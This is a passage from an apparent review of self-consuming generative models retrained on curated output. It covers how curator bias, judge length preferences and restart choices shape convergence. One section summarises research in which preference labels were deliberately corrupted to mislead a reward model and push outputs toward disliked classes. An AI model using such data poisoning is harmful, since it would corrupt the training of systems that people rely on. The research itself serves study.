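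Wei and colleagues also considered how a developer might design the reference data. They looked for the lowest-cost mixture that would keep frogs, horses, ships and lorries each at 8 per cent or more of the images. The chosen mixture consisted almost entirely of those four classes, with a few cars and no images of the other five. It made up 33 per cent of the training data, and all four classes were still above the target after 20 rounds. An even mixture at 50 per cent cost slightly less but missed the target for all four. In a similar test with GPT-2, world news reached 14 per cent against a target of 15. The designed mixtures worked fairly well, but they pull the model towards what the developer wants to preserve, which need not resemble the real distribution.

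### Where there is no fresh truth

All of this assumes that someone can get new data from the true source. That is possible for arithmetic or the next day's weather. For a forecast about the next century, or a historical question whose evidence has disappeared, people can supply more answers, but those answers express what they believe.

If human answers in the running example average 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate settles at about 0.16 with w = 2 and 10 per cent human data. If people share the curator's mistake and their answers average 0, the estimate goes to 0 whatever the share of human data. Reusing old data and penalizing departures from a reference model have a similar limitation, since both can only hold a model near what it learned earlier.

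Fresh data on questions that people can check may not improve the estimate on questions they can't. If topics were as separate as the perpendicular directions in Yi and colleagues' regression, fresh data on mathematics would correct the estimate for mathematics but leave the estimate for politics at the curator's centre. A neural network shares much of what it learns across topics, so both corrections and the curator's mistakes might carry over from one topic to another.

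Even where the truth is accessible, data that look fresh may come from the retraining loop. If half of the supposedly fresh 10 per cent were accepted model output, the fixed point at w = 2 would fall from 0.32 to about 0.19. Labelling the sources would solve that problem. It would not help with another that Bakshi and Chakraborty raise at the end of their paper, which is that people who read a lot of model output may start to write like it. Their new text would then be human but still carry some of the curator's bias.

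## Do trained neural networks behave as the theorems say?

The theorems assume that retraining either fits a simple statistical model or exactly reproduces the data the curator keeps. A neural network does neither, because it learns only part of what its training data contain and adds errors of its own. Simulations with linear models can't show how much this matters, so the evidence has to come from experiments that repeatedly retrain real networks. These experiments often use another network as the curator.

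### Handwritten digits

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers, on only 500 real digits. The curator was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round it rated the generator's images for realism, and the researchers retrained the generator on the top 10 per cent for each digit. Choosing separately for each digit kept the easiest digits from dominating the training set.

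The main measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network turns each real and generated image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. A lower FID means the generated images are more like the real ones as a group. With a curator trained on 60,000 real images, FID fell quickly and then levelled off, and the best generator reached 21.17 after 40 rounds. A generator trained directly on the same images scored 17.56. Without a curator, the images deteriorated badly.

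The filter therefore gave the generator much of the benefit of training on images it had never seen. Curators trained on fewer real images helped less, and with the weaker ones FID stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved FID, but it still prevented the collapse that occurred without it. These results fit the theory, in which any long-run improvement has to come from information in the curator.

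The results were less favourable on a second measure, the negative evidence lower bound (negative ELBO), which indicates how improbable real test images are under a model. Lower is better, and a generator that can't draw some real styles of handwriting scores badly. In separate runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues enlarged the training batch by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round. The score improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. All three runs ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on the 60,000 real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds, so FID alone would not have revealed the reversal.

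The regression theory predicts an early gain followed by a loss when the curator is mildly biased. It also predicts that larger batches don't change the end point. In these runs, larger batches sped up the early rounds but hardly changed the final score.

### Other explanations for the plateau

Yi and colleagues interpret the final level as the curator's centre. They also mention two limitations that could have caused it. The first generator had little variety because it was trained on 500 images, and the curator rejected too many of the digits that are hard to generate.

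The theorem is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the scores level off because the first generator has limited variety, since the starting model has no lasting effect in a contraction. If the 500 images determine where the scores level off, the loop is not behaving like the regression and is closer to the choice model of Ferbach and colleagues, in which the curator can never select an image that the first generator doesn't draw.

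The digit curator also differs from the theorem's, because it applies a preference through a relative threshold. In theory, that narrows the output towards the images the curator rates highest. Narrowing would explain the reversal in the negative ELBO just as well as a biased centre would, since a generator that produces only neat digits will assign low probability to untidy real ones.

But the narrowing was far from complete. If the rankings had been consistent and the copying exact, 40 rounds would have left only the top 10⁻⁴⁰ of the first generator's distribution. An FID of about 21 suggests that much more variety survived. The generator probably restored some variety in every round, because it learns an approximate rule for turning random numbers into digits instead of storing the kept images. In that respect it falls between the developer who resets the noise and the one who copies the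 accepted samples.

Comparing runs from different starting points would be a sharper test. With the same curator, the theorem implies that a run starting from 60,000 images should get worse until it scores the same as a run starting from 500. Yi and colleagues tried starts of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 60,000 images, but they discuss whether filtering helped in each case, not whether the runs ended with the same score.

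### News summaries

The second network experiment by Yi and colleagues used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. They first trained it on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers kept the 12.5 per cent of its summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, here the article's real summary. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around their starting value.

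This curator consults the truth in every round, so the experiment can show improvement and a plateau, but not a drift towards a wrong belief. ROUGE-1 is biased in that it can favour a summary that has the right words but gets the facts wrong. But the researchers also used ROUGE-1 to test the model, so a drift towards such summaries would have looked like progress.

The theorem also does not explain the improvement. The model always generated the most probable next word, so it produced one summary per article and the curator could choose only among articles. In the regression, a model that generates without noise never changes, because refitting it to its own predictions returns the same model. The language model improved anyway, perhaps because training on its most successful summaries taught it patterns that also worked for other articles.

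### Preferences that the researchers chose

The curator's target is easier to identify when researchers set the preference themselves. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and assigned rewards from 10 for an aeroplane and 9 for a car down to 1 for a lorry. A classifier decided what each image showed. In each round, a diffusion model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers retrained it on 25,000 that simulated users had chosen. The share of aeroplanes and the average reward rose over the rounds, while image quality did not fall noticeably. Results were similar with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

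The model moved in the direction that Ferbach and colleagues' theory predicts, but seems to have moved more slowly. If all ten classes start equally common, the average reward is 5.5. If users then chose one image from each pair by the e^r rule and the next model copied their choices exactly, the average would rise to about 7.0 in one round. Wei and Zhang measured 6.36 after one round. The comparison is rough because their simulated users relied on a learned reward model, whose scores may not match the true rewards.

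Wei and Zhang also corrupted 20 per cent of the preference labels used to train the reward model. Random corruption made progress towards the preferred classes weaker and erratic, and results varied a lot between runs. When they chose which labels to corrupt in order to mislead the model, the output moved towards the classes users liked least, such as horses and ships. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real mix of classes but not closer to what users wanted.

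Their theory explains the results under deliberate corruption. The average of e^r is guaranteed to increase if the rewards behind the corrupted choices are positively correlated with the genuine rewards, but not if the correlation is negative. The erratic results under random corruption are harder to explain, since random errors should mostly slow the loop down. One possible reason is that a reward model trained on randomly wrong labels can learn consistent errors, which it then repeats across all 50,000 images.

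### Judge models over many rounds

In their study of curators who take turns at random, Falahati and colleagues replaced the simple class preferences with three existing networks that score images: PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. They ran 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, keeping 2,500 of 50,000 images in each round. FID worsened to between about 60 and 72 with one network and to between 52 and 58 with two, but stayed near 44 with all three.

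The images also lost variety in a quality that the judges were not scoring. When PickScore and ImageReward shared the selection, the images' aesthetic scores became about as uniform as they did with a single judge. A loop can therefore lose variety in a quality that nobody is trying to control, which makes it harder to interpret a plateau as the curator's belief about that quality.

The same researchers also retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model, for 30 rounds, each time on a selection from 500 of its own texts. Two judges scored the texts, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Selecting only for helpfulness raised the helpfulness score and lowered the safety score, and selecting only for safety did the reverse. When the judges had equal influence, both scores stayed competitive, and about 60 per cent of the word pairs in the output were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent under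 either judge alone.

These runs show that a language model can keep growing closer to a particular judge's preferences for many rounds. They don't show what the model would converge to, because a rising score or pass rate measures only agreement with the judge that selects the data. To learn that, the researchers would have needed to find out what kind of text each judge rates highest, using a test separate from the training loop.

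### Tastes in length

Length is a useful test of judges' preferences because it is easy to measure. Much of this research uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who repeated DPO with preferences from a trained reward model. The answers improved but became wordier, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

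In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained for a single round gave answers about 200 characters longer when GPT-4o, as curator, chose the preferred answers than when the researchers simply preferred the answer from the larger of two models. The paper suggests that the cause is the known tendency of language-model judges to favour long answers.

A judge that favoured shorter essays moved a model the other way. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted a small Qwen model to write Chinese essays that sounded less artificial. Another language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each pair of the small model's essays twice, with the order reversed the second time. In 68 per cent of the pairs where the two verdicts agreed, it picked the shorter essay. The table shows how essay length changed when Qian trained the small model on these verdicts.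 The prompt asked for about 300 characters.

| Training data | Median length |
|---|---|
| Before training | 237 characters |
| 89 pairs | 151 |
| 240 pairs | 75 |
| 90 pairs of similar length | 121 |

(The text of the paper gives 170 characters for the pairs of similar length, instead of the 121 in its results table.)

This is the clearest case of a researcher measuring a judge's bias in the training data and finding the same bias in the trained model. It isn't a retraining loop, though, because every run started from the same model and used essays by that model. The fall from 151 to 75 therefore reflects more data and more training steps.

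It also doesn't show that the judge preferred 75-character essays. The essays in a pair never differed by more than 100 characters, and Qian rejected the 75-character model for its length before any judge compared its essays with the original ones. A judge that prefers 200 characters to 280 may well prefer 200 to 75. DPO had trained the model toward shorter essays and may have pushed it past the length the judge liked best.

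### Starting again or carrying on

Some loops retrain from a fixed base model in each round, while others continue from the latest model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can determine whether a trait grows. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of human nature, and repeatedly trained new models on the output. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in any round from the fourth on, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

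When each round trained the base model afresh on unselected output, the traits usually held steady or faded. In the version where models wrote free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. These exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew with one set of 24 starting examples, but with two more examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. Some models whose optimism grew ended up producing little but lucky emojis.

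Roe and colleagues then added a preference through DPO, assuming that users always prefer the newest model's answers to the original model's. When each round continued from the latest model, the traits often grew round after round, in some runs to an extreme. Growth was rare and stopped after the second round when training instead restarted from the original model each time.

Restarting each round from the base model limits how far repeated training can move a model. If one round can move it at most 10 points, ten rounds can move it up to 100 points when each continues from the last, but no more than 10 when each restarts. The estimates in the regression theorem have no such limit, because each refit depends only on the accepted data and not on a base model. With light training from a fixed base model, the limit may keep the model away from the curator's centre indefinitely.

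The preference in this experiment was for outputs more like the latest model's and less like the original's. Like a one-sided filter, it had a direction but no centre, and its target moved whenever the model changed.

### Finding a network curator's centre

In the regression, the researchers choose a number as the curator's centre. A network trained to judge images or text contains no such number, so they have to infer the centre from its decisions. Yi and colleagues infer it from the point where retraining levels off. The prediction that the model converges to the centre then can't fail, because wherever the model stops can count as the centre.

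An independent measurement could start with a single quality such as length. If a judge accepts 90 per cent of essays with 300 characters, 70 per cent of those with 200 or 400, and 30 per cent of those with 100 or 500, its centre for length appears to be 300. But if it also accepts chatty essays more often, and chatty essays tend to be short, retraining could settle well below 300. Qian ran into this problem when essays became shorter despite training on pairs of similar length, and attributes the change to the link between colloquial style and brevity. A centre for one quality can therefore mislead researchers unless they also measure the qualities that vary with it.

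Testing the curator on real data is not enough to predict where retraining ends, because the end point also depends on how the next model learns. In the running example with w = 2, the filtered real data average 0.72, but the loop with fixed noise ends at 0. If a curator's preferences change with what it sees, as in the model of Wei and colleagues, a measurement made before training will also gradually go out of date.

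None of these experiments located a network curator's centre in advance and then showed a model settling there, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The evidence is more direct for favourites. In several image experiments, the researchers chose a favourite class, and the output moved towards it or came to consist almost entirely of it. But they defined those preferences with formulas based on a classifier's output, so they already knew the favourite, whereas they would have to discover a learned judge's favourite.

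Falahati and colleagues came close to a test with a known centre when they retrained a small GPT-2 model for 20 rounds under two curators with different target lengths. Each curator penalised texts according to how far their word count was above or below its target. The researchers measured the entropy of the lengths, but not whether the texts reached the targets. Entropy stayed higher when the targets were further apart, which they take as evidence that the model had not settled on one compromise length. But if half of the texts had matched each target exactly, the entropy would be the same whether the targets were 5 words apart or 50. The increase with distance suggests that many texts matched neither target, and it doesn't show how close the model came to either one.
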